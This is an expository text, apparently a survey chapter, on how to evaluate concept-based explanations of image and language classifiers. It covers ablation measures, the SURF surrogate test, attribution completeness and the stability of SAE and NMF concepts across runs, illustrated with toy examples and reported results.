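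Fel and colleagues also plotted the curves at four depths of a ResNet-50, using eight importance methods, and the results improved towards the end of the network. This supports estimating importance at late layers, though the later heads are also simpler, which makes importance easier to estimate correctly.

The curves are less suited to comparing explanations that use different concepts. The other NMF solution for the toy classifier, whose concepts are the two inputs themselves, has a deletion curve of 7, 0, 0 on the first input. Its area is 1.75, which is better than the 2.25 of the more informative solution. The area under its insertion curve is also better, at 5.25 against 4.75. Coarse concepts that combine everything in an input tend to do well on both tests. To compare two importance methods, one should keep the concepts fixed. When the concepts differ, one should also check whether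 each concept describes anything narrower than "whatever is in this picture".

### Why averages undervalue rare concepts

An evaluator usually averages ablation results over the test set to get one number per concept. Suppose a film review classifier has two concepts and the test set has 1,000 reviews.

| Concept | Active in | Labels that flip on removal | Average over all inputs | Average where active |
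|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walked out of the cinema" | 10 reviews | 9 | 0.9% | 90% |
| "comments on the acting" | 1,000 reviews | 30 | 3% | 3% |

By the overall average, the acting concept matters more than three times as much. But in a review whose writer walked out, that concept nearly always decides the label. If removal changes nothing where the concept is inactive, the two averages are related by

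effect over all inputs = share of inputs where active × effect where active.

Le Bail and colleagues distinguish the *global* and *conditional* effects of removing a concept. They take the distinction from causal inference, where researchers separate the average effect of a treatment on everyone from its average effect on those who received it. The global effect is the natural measure of a classifier's overall behaviour, while the conditional effect is more useful for explaining an individual decision.

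The conditional effect has its own bias, because a method can score well by finding many concepts that are almost never active. It also depends on few inputs, only ten in the example, and on the threshold for "active". In Le Bail and colleagues' experiments, the concepts found by ICA were active on every input, so the two effects are equal for them, whereas a typical ClassifSAE concept was active on about a tenth of inputs. A comparison of these methods should report how often the concepts are active alongside the size of their effects.

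Li and colleagues compromise by giving more weight to inputs that activate the concept more strongly. This avoids a sharp threshold, but the result no longer has a simple reading such as "the share of labels that flip".

### Two objections to ablation

Kumar and Ahuja reject ablation as a measure of faithfulness, in part because it is unclear how to delete a concept. Setting the concept to a baseline such as zero should erase it completely and leave every other concept unchanged, but research on heatmaps has found that common baselines guarantee neither.

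Zeroing a concept's score and projecting out its direction can give different results when concept directions overlap. NMF writes the first toy input as 2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(0, 1, 1). Setting the first concept's score to zero leaves (0, 1, 1), and the score for A is 1. Projecting out the same direction with the formula of Li and colleagues leaves (−0.5, 1, 0.5), and the score for A is −0.5. Because the second concept points partly along the first concept's direction, the projection subtracts 2.5 copies of that direction instead of 2, which also removes part of the second concept.

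In NMF, a concept score of zero means that the concept is absent, but in PCA it means that an average amount of the concept is present. In the toy classifier, setting the score of PCA's only concept to zero gives the average activations, (1.5, 1.5, 3), and the score for A is still 6. A table that compares the effects of setting PCA and NMF concept scores to zero may therefore compare two different operations.

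Kumar and Ahuja also object that the altered activations may be unlike any that the network produces. A layer that ends in a ReLU never outputs −0.5, for example, and a highly non-linear network may react unpredictably to such values. They cite an attack in which researchers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs and so hid its dependence on undesirable features in realistic ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory and in experiments that common interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution.

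How much off-distribution activations distort the result depends on the head. A linear head computes the same weighted sum for any activations, realistic or not, so the fall in the class score is exactly the contribution that the evaluator subtracted. The off-distribution objection therefore matters little for changes to activations when the network is split just before the last layer, as is common. It still applies to grey patches in images and to splits at earlier layers. Even with a linear head, the result doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a real photograph of a car without wheels, because other activations would change along with "wheel".

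### Keeping the altered activations realistic

A simple alternative to setting a concept's score to zero is to replace it with the concept's average score. This avoids extreme values, but the average, like zero, may not occur in the data. If "wheel" has a score of 4 in half the pictures and 0 in the rest, the average is 2, which no picture has. Using the average also changes the scores of pictures that contain no wheel.

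*Resampling* takes the concept's score from another input, so each score is one that the network really produces, though the combination may still be new. In the toy classifier, both inputs satisfy h3 = h1 + h2, but giving the first input the second one's value of h1 produces (1, 1, 3), which breaks that relation. It is more accurate to average the output over the values that the concept could plausibly take given everything else, but Kumar and Ahuja note that this takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

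*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists more elaborate remedies. One chooses the replacement values that distort the activations least. Another trains a diffusion model on recorded activations and uses it to make altered activations realistic again. Grant and colleagues adapt a training loss that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones, which they say makes harmful divergence less likely.

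These remedies reduce the off-distribution problem, but they can make the deletion problem worse. If every car in the training pictures has wheels, the nearest realistic activations to "car without wheels" may encode wheels again. Inpainting has the same risk because the image model may paint a new wheel into the gap. A generative model also introduces its own errors, and the evaluator has to trust the model as well as the explanation.

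Realistic activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound test. Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmful and harmless divergence from realistic activations. Conversely, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a finding that swapping part of the activations between inputs can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is. The paper also notes that the field lacked cases in which the harmful interventions were known in advance, and it aims to supply such cases and test detectors against them.

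One check that takes little compute is to measure how far the altered activations lie from the nearest recorded ones. Fel and colleagues did this for reconstructions before any concept was removed. On an EfficientNetV2 image network, PCA scored 2.44, NMF 1.98 and k-means 1.76, where lower is closer. Repeating the calculation after each removal would show which concepts, when removed, move the activations furthest from the recorded ones.

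A large effect may only reflect a large disturbance, so the other check is to move the activations the same distance in random directions. In the toy classifier, projecting out the direction (1, 1, 1), which represents no particular concept, lowers the first input's score for A from 7 to 1, while removing the concept h1 lowers it only to 3. But projecting out (1, 1, 1) moves the activations by about 3.5 and removing h1 moves them by only 2, so removing the concept has the larger effect per unit of distance.

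### How well the measures agree

With so many possible choices, it matters whether different ablation measures rank concepts in the same way. Li and colleagues combined two kinds of change, removing a concept by projection and adding a tiny amount of it, with four ways of recording the result:

- the change in the training loss;
- the KL divergence between the outputs;
- the change in the score of the predicted class;
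- the change in the score of the true class.

That makes eight candidate measures. They tested seven, leaving out tiny additions with KL divergence because it was too slow to compute.

The main experiments used the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with further layers and GPT-2 small as checks. They tested 100 single neurons and 100 SAE concepts on 327,680 tokens of text. These models predict the next token rather than choosing among classes such as "sport" and "politics".

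Li and colleagues first tested reliability. A reliable measure should give a concept a similar value on different parts of the data. They split the data into J subsets and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient from psychological testing:

α = J/(J − 1) · (1 − sum of the subsets' variances / variance of the total),

where each variance is taken across concepts and the total adds up a concept's values over the subsets. If all subsets give identical values, α is 1. If they are unrelated, it is about 0. The customary minimum is 0.9, and the measure that combined tiny additions with the training loss fell below it. Li and colleagues suspect that the gradient and the loss are too closely linked by training. A plausible reading is that training has already driven the average gradient of the loss close to zero, so what remains is mostly noise. The other six measures passed.

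Reliable measures can still measure different things, so Li and colleagues also compared how the six measures ranked concepts. The average correlation was about 0.5 by Kendall's τ, the share of concept pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, switching from one acceptable measure to another would therefore reverse about a quarter of the comparisons between concepts on average, which is a lot when the goal is to determine which of two concepts matters more.

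Measures agreed more when they used the same kind of change or recorded it in the same way. This fits the results of Le Bail and colleagues, whose three quantities all described the same removal and agreed closely. The ablation measures correlated less with readability, between 0 and 0.3, which suggests that they capture something separate from it. But there was no correct ranking to compare the measures with, so even those that agree may share a mistake.

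Li and colleagues argue that their measures carry over to images because the formulas use only activations and outputs. The formulas also apply to text classifiers, but the results may differ for both kinds of classifier. A test set of a few thousand inputs could give much lower reliability than hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so different ways of recording the output may agree more than they do over a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. If the head is linear, a tiny addition has the same effect on a class score for every input, so its perfect reliability is not evidence that the measure is good.

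Both checks are easy to repeat for any classifier. The first is to split the test inputs into subsets, calculate α for each measure, and drop any measure with α below 0.9. The second is to compare the remaining measures' concept rankings under at least two kinds of removal. If concept X ranks above concept Y under one kind and below it under the other, the ablation results don't support a claim about which concept matters more.

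## Testing the importance scores by predicting from them

Ablation can show that an explanation ranks its concepts correctly, but most explanations also give each concept an importance score, which can be wrong even if the ranking is right. A stricter test uses the importance scores to predict the class scores, then compares these predictions with the network's output.

### Good concepts with wrong importance scores

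Most methods find the concepts first and estimate their importance afterwards, so the importance scores can be wrong even if the concepts are good. Fel and colleagues give the example of a picture of a St Bernard. A "grass" concept may help to reconstruct the network's activations for that picture, but the network doesn't need grass to recognise the breed, so an explanation that ranked grass first would be misleading.

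Reconstruction tests can't detect this mistake because they don't use the importance scores. Fidelity compares g(h) with g(D(E(h))), which involves only the encoder, the decoder and the head. Replacing every importance score with a random number would change neither fidelity nor the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues.

### How SURF works

Kumar and Ahuja designed Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) to close this gap, and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. A *surrogate* is a simpler function that computes the model's output from the explanation. They set three requirements for a test based on one:

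- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation is complicated, the reader still doesn't know how the network reached its answer.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores.
- The errors should cover all the outputs, not just the score of the predicted or true class.

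SURF's surrogate multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results:

ŝ = α₁·c₁ + α₂·c₂ + … + αₖ·cₖ + b,

where ŝ is the predicted score for one class, α₁ to αₖ are the importance scores for that class, and b is the constant that the head adds for it. The surrogate has no trainable parameters.

This form comes from the network's own last layer, which computes w·h + b for each class. If |w| is the length of the weight vector w, then

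w·h = |w| · (w/|w|)·h.

The head can therefore serve as its own explanation, with a single concept per class. The direction w/|w| is the concept and the length |w| is its importance. SURF applies this formula to the concept scores and importances of the explanation under test. Because it doesn't rebuild the activations, it doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving out concepts that the head ignores.

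SURF then measures two errors:

score error = mean of |s − ŝ| over all test inputs and all classes,

probability error = mean over the test inputs of ½·(|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …),

where s is the network's class score, and p and p̂ are the class probabilities that softmax computes from the network's scores and the surrogate's. The probability error is the average total variation distance, the same distance that Le Bail and colleagues use for ablation. A value of 0.2 means that, on average, a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes.

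Each error measure makes up for a weakness of the other. Class scores have no fixed scale, and averaging over many classes shrinks the effect of an error in the predicted class. With 101 classes, an error of 10 in the predicted class alone adds only about 0.1 to the score error. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the predicted class often has most of the probability, so a surrogate can get the probabilities nearly right while badly misjudging the scores of the other classes. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a person's age, only the score error applies.

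### The toy classifier with swapped importances

The toy explanation has one concept for h1 and one for h2. Its importances are 2 and 0 for class A, and 0 and 2 for class B. Swapping them gives 0 and 2 for A, and 2 and 0 for B.

| | Network | Original importances | Swapped importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for first input (A, B) | 7, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Scores for second input (A, B) | 5, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
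| Score error | | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability error | | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Matching labels | | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With the original importances, the four errors in the class scores are 3, 0, 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The importances match the head's weights, so this error comes entirely from the missing concept for h3. Swapping the importances changes the errors to 5, 2, 1 and 2, which average 2.5. The fidelity error is 3 and recovery accuracy is 50% in both cases.

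Counting matching labels would not have revealed the swap. On the second input, the swapped importances even look better, since they give the right label and a probability error of 0.15 instead of 0.61. SURF's errors are therefore more useful when averaged over many inputs than when taken from a single one.

### A test with random explanations

Nobody knows the correct faithfulness score for an explanation of a real network, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect one and the fully random one come from the earlier check on ConceptSHAP's trained map. They explain a ResNet-50 that Kumar and Ahuja had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The third keeps the perfect explanation's directions but draws each importance at random between 0 and 1. A sound measure should give no error for the perfect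 explanation, some for the one with random importances, and the most for the fully random one.

SURF was compared with the measures that came with ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations directly, while ConceptSHAP's uses the trained map. The results are averages over 10 seeds.

| Measure | Result | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's | matching labels | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
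| | probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's | matching labels | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| | probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | matching labels | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| | score error | 0 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| | probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranks all three explanations in the expected order. ICE's measure rates the random importances as perfect, and ConceptSHAP's rates the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. ConceptSHAP's measure does put these two in the right order when the comparison uses the average error in the class scores, which was 1.97 for the perfect explanation and 168 for the fully random one. Neither ICE's measure nor ConceptSHAP's uses the importances, so changing them affects neither result under any comparison.

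Much of this follows from the definitions. When the explanation consists of the head's weights, SURF's surrogate equals the head, so its error had to be zero. ICE's measure had to give the same result for the perfect and random importance scores. The test confirms that SURF uses the scores, but it is weaker evidence that SURF can separate good scores from bad ones in practice.

Each class has only one concept, so a random importance just makes that class's score larger or smaller. The test therefore doesn't cover the more common mistake of assigning importance to the wrong concept within a class, such as giving "windscreen" the importance that belongs to "wheel".

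The random importances may also be on the wrong scale, since they lie between 0 and 1 while the true ones are the lengths of the weight vectors, which Kumar and Ahuja don't report. If one class has a score of 8 and the other 100 have scores of 0, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.97. Dividing all the scores by four keeps that class in the lead but lowers its probability to 0.07, a probability error of 0.90. The results for random importances are similar, with 97.5% of labels intact and a probability error of 0.862. Scale is unlikely to be the only cause, because the ranking of the classes also changed. The rank correlation between SURF's class scores and the network's was only 0.13, and shrinking all the scores equally would have left it at 1.

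Kumar and Ahuja proposed both the measure and the test, and chose the requirements that SURF meets. An independent test could give each class several concepts and shuffle the true importances among them. This would keep the scale the same but assign importances to the wrong concepts, which is the kind of error that matters to a reader.

### When the contributions add up to the output

The surrogate assumes that a class score is a sum of separate contributions from the concepts. Kůr and colleagues worked out when this is true. They consider a single input x and write φᵢ(x) for the contribution of concept i, and b for the class score that the head gives when all concept scores are zero. The explanation has *attribution completeness* if

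b + φ₁(x) + … + φₖ(x) = f(x).

For explanations that fall short of this, they prove that

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

The *attribution error* is the root-mean-square difference between the sum on the left and the network's class score. The *additivity error* is the root-mean-square difference between the same sum and the class score of the reconstruction, g(D(c)). The inequality therefore follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance from the network's score to the sum can't exceed the distance from the network's score to the reconstruction's score plus the distance from the reconstruction's score to the sum.

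The contributions can come from occlusion, gradient times input or *insertion*, which restores one concept while all the others are at zero and records the change in the class score. Suppose that the decoder followed by the head is *affine*, meaning that it computes a weighted sum plus a constant:

g(D(c)) = b + a₁·c₁ + … + aₖ·cₖ.

When the head is linear, occlusion, gradient times input and insertion all give the same contributions. For insertion, the calculation is (b + aᵢ·cᵢ) − b = aᵢ·cᵢ. The contributions add up to the reconstructed score, so the additivity error is zero. This holds even if the encoder is non-linear, so it applies to NMF, k-means and SAEs as well as PCA.

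This result weakens one of Kumar and Ahuja's objections to ICE's measure. They consider its surrogate too complex because it needs about 614,000 arithmetic operations to compute the outputs from the concept scores, while SURF's needs 200. But when the decoder and the head are both affine, one can compute the weights aᵢ in advance, and ICE's surrogate becomes a weighted sum like SURF's. The measures then differ mainly in that ICE's uses the head's weights for the concepts, while SURF uses the importances that the reader sees. Running SURF's surrogate with each set in turn shows how much of the error comes from the importances. In the toy classifier, the swapped importances account for 1 of the 2.5 points.

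Concept contributions to a probability generally don't add up to the predicted probability, because softmax isn't affine. The toy explanation reconstructs the first input with scores of 4 and 2, which gives class A a probability of 0.88. With both concept scores at zero, the probability is 0.5. Insertion gives the concepts contributions of 0.48 and −0.38, which add to the 0.5 baseline to make 0.60. Occlusion gives 0.76 and −0.10, which make 1.16 with the baseline, an impossible probability. It is safer to explain the class scores and convert them to probabilities afterwards.

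For smooth functions that aren't affine, Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error by the curvature. Suppose that the slope of g(D(c)) changes by at most M per unit of distance. At a distance d from zero, the function then differs from its tangent at zero by at most (M/2)·d². For insertion, the argument goes as follows:

1. The reconstruction uses all the concept scores together, at distance ‖c‖, so its score differs from the tangent by at most (M/2)·‖c‖².
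2. The score with only concept i present differs from the tangent by at most (M/2)·cᵢ². Over all the concepts, these differences add up to at most (M/2)·‖c‖² too.
3. The sum of the contributions can therefore differ from the reconstructed score by at most M·‖c‖².

Taking the root mean square over the inputs gives

additivity error ≤ M·√(mean of ‖c‖⁴).

The bound also holds for occlusion and gradient times input.

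In Kůr and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment, the additivity error for the four affine decoders was below 0.00002, which is negligible next to a fidelity error of about 6. With the non-linear decoder and 50 concepts just before the last layer, the additivity error was 4.46 for occlusion, as mentioned earlier, 2.40 for insertion and 0.09 for gradient times input. The bound on the attribution error was about 1,700, far too high to be useful. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this decoder, because it contains ReLUs, whose slope jumps at zero, so there is generally no finite M. They estimated one from sampled pairs of nearby concept scores. The error for gradient times input is probably low because a ReLU network without added constants always equals its gradient times its input.

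A small attribution error can also be a coincidence. For occlusion with the non-linear decoder, the attribution error was sometimes smaller than the fidelity error because the additivity error partly cancelled the fidelity error.

Attribution completeness requires only that the contributions add up to the score, however they are divided. One NMF solution for the toy classifier has contributions of 6 and 1 to the first input's score of 7, but contributions of 1 and 6 would also satisfy completeness. SURF is stricter because the same importances have to work for every input. The correct importances for class A are 3 and 1, which reproduce the scores of 7 and 5 exactly. Swapping them gives 5 and 7, an error of 2 on each input.

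### Where SURF can mislead

SURF applies only to concepts just before the final linear layer. At earlier layers, a single number per concept and class generally can't describe what the rest of the network does, so even the best importances would leave an error. Kumar and Ahuja leave this case to future work. The attribution error is an alternative because it allows a concept's contribution per unit of concept score to vary between inputs. For example, in FaCT, the classifier by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, the factors that multiply the concept scores change from one input to the next, so there are no fixed importances for SURF to test.

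SURF also penalises importance scores that were never meant as weights. In their comparison of methods, Kumar and Ahuja used Sobol indices for CRAFT and Shapley values for ConceptSHAP. The Sobol indices of the two NMF concepts above, 0.97 and 0.03, rank the concepts correctly, but as weights they give class A a score of 0.97·2 + 0.03·1 = 1.97 on the first input instead of 7. MCD has an advantage here because its importances are projections of the head's weights. For ICE, Kumar and Ahuja used "the TCAV method", which in the paper by Zhang and colleagues means the average rate of change, the correct weight at the last layer. The original TCAV score, a share of inputs, would be a poor weight.

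The scale of the importances alone can make the score error rank explanations in the wrong order. Halving the toy explanation's original importances, from 2 to 1, raises the score error from 1.5 to 3. That is worse than the 2.5 for the swapped importances, although the halved ones still assign each concept to the right class. Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that a reader can't work out the class scores from the halved numbers alone. But many explanations present importance as a ranking or a percentage, which readers aren't meant to multiply by anything.

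A simple remedy is to multiply all the importances by a single factor, chosen on separate inputs to minimise the score error, and to report the error with and without it. Unlike ConceptSHAP's trained map, a single factor can't memorise the outputs. For the toy explanation, with the factor chosen on the same two inputs for simplicity, the error is 1.5 for both the original and the halved importances and 2.25 for the swapped ones, so the swapped importances are correctly ranked as worse.

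Importances must also be multiplied by the kind of concept scores they were computed for. NMF gives the first toy input concept scores of 2 and 1, and with weights of 3 and 1, these give 7. Projecting the activations onto the same two directions instead gives scores of 5 and 4, and the same weights then give 19. The directions overlap, so the projections count the third activation twice. This could affect ConceptSHAP in the comparison, because Kumar and Ahuja used projections for its concept scores, and its directions need not be at right angles.

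MCD has an attribution error of zero only because it includes the remainder that its concepts leave out. Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero because people can't interpret it, so the same explanation has a nonzero error under SURF. Their choice makes sense for judging what the named concepts explain.

Finally, importances fitted to the network's outputs can have a lower error than the correct ones. The bottleneck fitted to the toy classifier earlier, with weights of 3 and 1 for class A, has a SURF score error of zero on the two inputs, while the head's own weights have an error of 1.5. Yet the bottleneck gives the wrong label for activations of (2, 3, 0). When a method fits its importances this way, one should compare them with the weights aᵢ and test them on inputs where the usual correlations between activations don't hold.

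## Measuring whether the explanation stays the same

A stability test compares several explanations of the same network with one another, whereas the tests so far compare an explanation with the network. If the same extractor returns "wheel" on one run and "shiny metal" on the next, the explanation depends on something besides the classifier.

Four different questions go under the name of stability.

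| Question | What changes | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Do the concepts recur with a new seed? | the random numbers that the extractor starts from | concept directions |
| Do they recur with a new sample of data? | the particular inputs, drawn from the same source | concept directions |
| Do they recur with a different probe set? | the source of the inputs, and sometimes of the concept labels | concept directions and names |
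| Do the scores hold under a small change of input? | one input, while the concepts stay fixed | concept scores and importance scores |

An extractor's concepts can stay the same across random seeds but change across data samples. Exact PCA, for example, uses no random numbers, so its concepts don't depend on the seed, but they can change a great deal when it is fitted to a new sample.

### Matching the concepts of two runs

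Most extractors return concepts in no fixed order, so the third concept of one run may correspond to the eighth of the next. The usual way to match concepts across runs has three steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity v·v′ / (|v|·|v′|) between every direction v from the first run and every direction v′ from the second. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
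2. Find the one-to-one assignment with the largest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every possibility.
3. Average the similarities of the assigned pairs.

Suppose that two runs with three concepts each give these similarities:

| | Run 2, concept 1 | Run 2, concept 2 | Run 2, concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, concept 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Run 1, concept 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
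| Run 1, concept 3 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The best assignment uses 0.95, 0.55 and 0.58, which average 0.69. A greedy procedure that always takes the highest remaining number picks 0.95 and 0.60 and is left with 0.30 for the last pair. Its average is 0.62, which understates how stable the explanation is.

Some researchers pair each concept with its nearest neighbour in the other run, which gives (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.58)/3 = 0.71. Two concepts from run 1 then share a partner, and the third concept of run 2 has none. The choice seems to matter little for large sets of concepts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two procedures matched almost the same concepts.

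An average of 0.69 could mean that every concept changed somewhat, or that most stayed the same and a few disappeared. Many papers therefore count the concepts whose match exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, only the first concept does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average, the share above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder's directions to match. These three numbers can differ widely for the same pair of runs.

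Reversing a PCA direction and its scores leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the sign of the cosine doesn't matter when comparing PCA directions. NMF scores and most SAE scores can't be negative, so opposite directions are different concepts.

A high cosine can also overstate how similar two explanations are. One NMF solution for the toy classifier has the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the other uses the inputs (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) as its directions. The matched pairs each have a cosine of 5/√28, or 0.94, yet the two solutions explain the first input's score quite differently, as shown earlier. Non-negative directions often share a common part, and even the unmatched pairs here have a cosine of 0.76. Reporting the average for unmatched pairs alongside the matched average reveals this overlap.

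### Matching directions and matching scores

Two concepts can have the same direction but respond to different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare the scores c and c′ of two concepts with

score similarity = mean of c·c′ / √(mean of c² · mean of c′²).

They prove that this similarity and the cosine of the directions can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, one run may have a single "wheel" concept while the other has separate concepts for car wheels and bicycle wheels, and all three may have the same direction. If cars account for half of the "wheel" concept's total squared score, the similarity between "wheel" and "car wheel" is √0.5, or about 0.71, although the cosine of their directions is 1.

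For a linear head with weight matrix W, they also show that

similarity of effects on the output = score similarity × cosine of W·v and W·v′.

In the toy classifier, the directions for h1 and h3 are at right angles, so they would count as unrelated in a matching test. But the head adds 2 points to class A for each unit of h1 and 1 point for each unit of h3, so W·v and W·v′ are parallel. The score similarity over the two inputs is 4.5/√(2.5 · 9), or 0.95, and the similarity of effects is also 0.95. If one run found h1 and another found h3, the explanations would contain different concepts but give very similar accounts of what pushes the score towards A.

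With real SAEs, matching directions usually have matching scores. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the scores of matched concepts in two of its three settings. The median correlation for second-best matches was at most 0.03.

### A new sample of data

Fel and colleagues tested stability using subsets of 1,000 images, ten ImageNet classes and three image networks. Lower scores mean more stable concepts. k-means scored between 0.04 and 0.08, NMF between 0.14 and 0.17, and PCA between 0.38 and 0.43.

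PCA probably does badly because it orders directions by variance. When two directions have nearly equal variance, replacing a few pictures can rotate them within their shared plane. The reconstruction may hardly change, but different crops will score highest on each concept.

### A new random seed

Most of the evidence on seeds comes from SAEs trained on language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 concepts each on Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. The two runs shared 42% of their concepts under the strict criterion, which also requires the encoders to match. For SAEs with 131,000 concepts trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of a run's concepts appeared in none of the other runs. Many of these had clear, accurate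 descriptions, so a readable concept won't necessarily recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each concept recurs across runs. They found that 52.2% of concepts recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 9.8% recurred in at most 5%. With longer training, the second share fell and levelled off at about 8%.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This is compatible with the 42%, which is a share above a threshold rather than an average. They also used a smaller SAE and chose the training settings that gave the best agreement between runs. The average cosine ranged from 0.51 for the least frequently active concepts to 0.96 for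 the most frequent. An explanation is therefore least repeatable for rare concepts, which may still decide individual cases.

Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues got the best agreement from TopK and a variant of it. Paulo and Belrose found that older ReLU SAEs, trained with a penalty on the scores, were more stable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable, with 81% of its concepts recurring in nearly every run. Many concepts in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were almost never active, which lowers the average and may account for the difference.

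Larger SAEs tend to be less stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of concepts with a match fell from 91.8% in SAEs with 512 concepts to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also used twice as many concepts per input. Using more concepts per input also reduces stability. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each setting and found that 64.2% of concepts were stable with 64 active per input, 55.7% with 128 and only 3.4% with 256. At the last setting most concepts were dead, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

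These trends suggest that a classifier explained with 20 concepts may have a more stable explanation than a language model explained with 32,768. This is an extrapolation, but running the extractor several times would test it and takes little compute. Lim and colleagues offer a rough substitute for cases where rerunning takes too much compute. Contrary to their expectation, concepts whose directions had close neighbours within the same run were more likely to recur in other runs. Ranking concepts by this property alone placed a stable concept above an unstable one 82% of the time.

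### Tying the concepts to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same instability in image models and changed the SAE to reduce it. An ordinary SAE can place its concept directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations,

vᵢ = wᵢ₁·a₁ + … + wᵢₙ·aₙ,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Using every recorded activation would be too slow, so a₁ to aₙ are 32,000 k-means centres. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small correction to each direction, whose size the user limits.

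The comparison used DINOv2, an image network that produces general-purpose activations, with 2,000 concepts and four random seeds. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) that accept negative activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Average matched cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
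| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

RA-SAE was as stable as the two NMF methods and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed.

Two details make the 0.93 somewhat less striking. In the published pseudocode, each concept starts at the k-means centre with the same number. If the runs share centres, they all begin with the same directions, which may account for some of the agreement. The directions of the three most stable methods were also much more alike within a run than those of the other SAEs, which raises the cosine of any pair. Neither would explain the whole gap between 0.54 and 0.93, but a fairer test would recompute the centres for each seed and report the unmatched average.

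### A different probe set

Recomputing the explanation on a new sample from the same source tests for chance variation. Using a probe set from another source can change the explanation legitimately, because a network may use different properties to recognise kitchens than it uses to recognise streets.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used three methods and two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene.

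- The first predicts the network's output from the concept labels. With ADE20k it explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and with Pascal by plaything and road.
- NetDissect gives each unit of the network the name of the concept that activates it most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two collections. One was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal.
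- TCAV gave each concept two directions, one from each collection. Over 32 concepts, the average cosine between the two was only about 0.08.

The first result may partly reflect vocabulary, because a method can't name an ice rink if its probe set has no such label. The TCAV result is harder to dismiss, since it compares the same concepts, and TCAV's linear classifiers detected those concepts well in their own picture collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the data are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. A linear classifier can use anything that accompanies dogs in its training pictures, so two classifiers can both detect dogs while relying on different clues.

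They recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data. All three methods rely on human concept labels, so the numbers don't apply to extractors that find their own concepts. But those extractors also depend on their inputs.

### A small change to the input

To test whether the concept scores are stable, one keeps the concepts fixed, makes a small change to the input, such as moving an image by a few pixels or replacing a word with a synonym, and recomputes the scores. The network's activations and class scores may change too, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The change in the concept scores therefore needs to be compared with the change in the activations and class scores.

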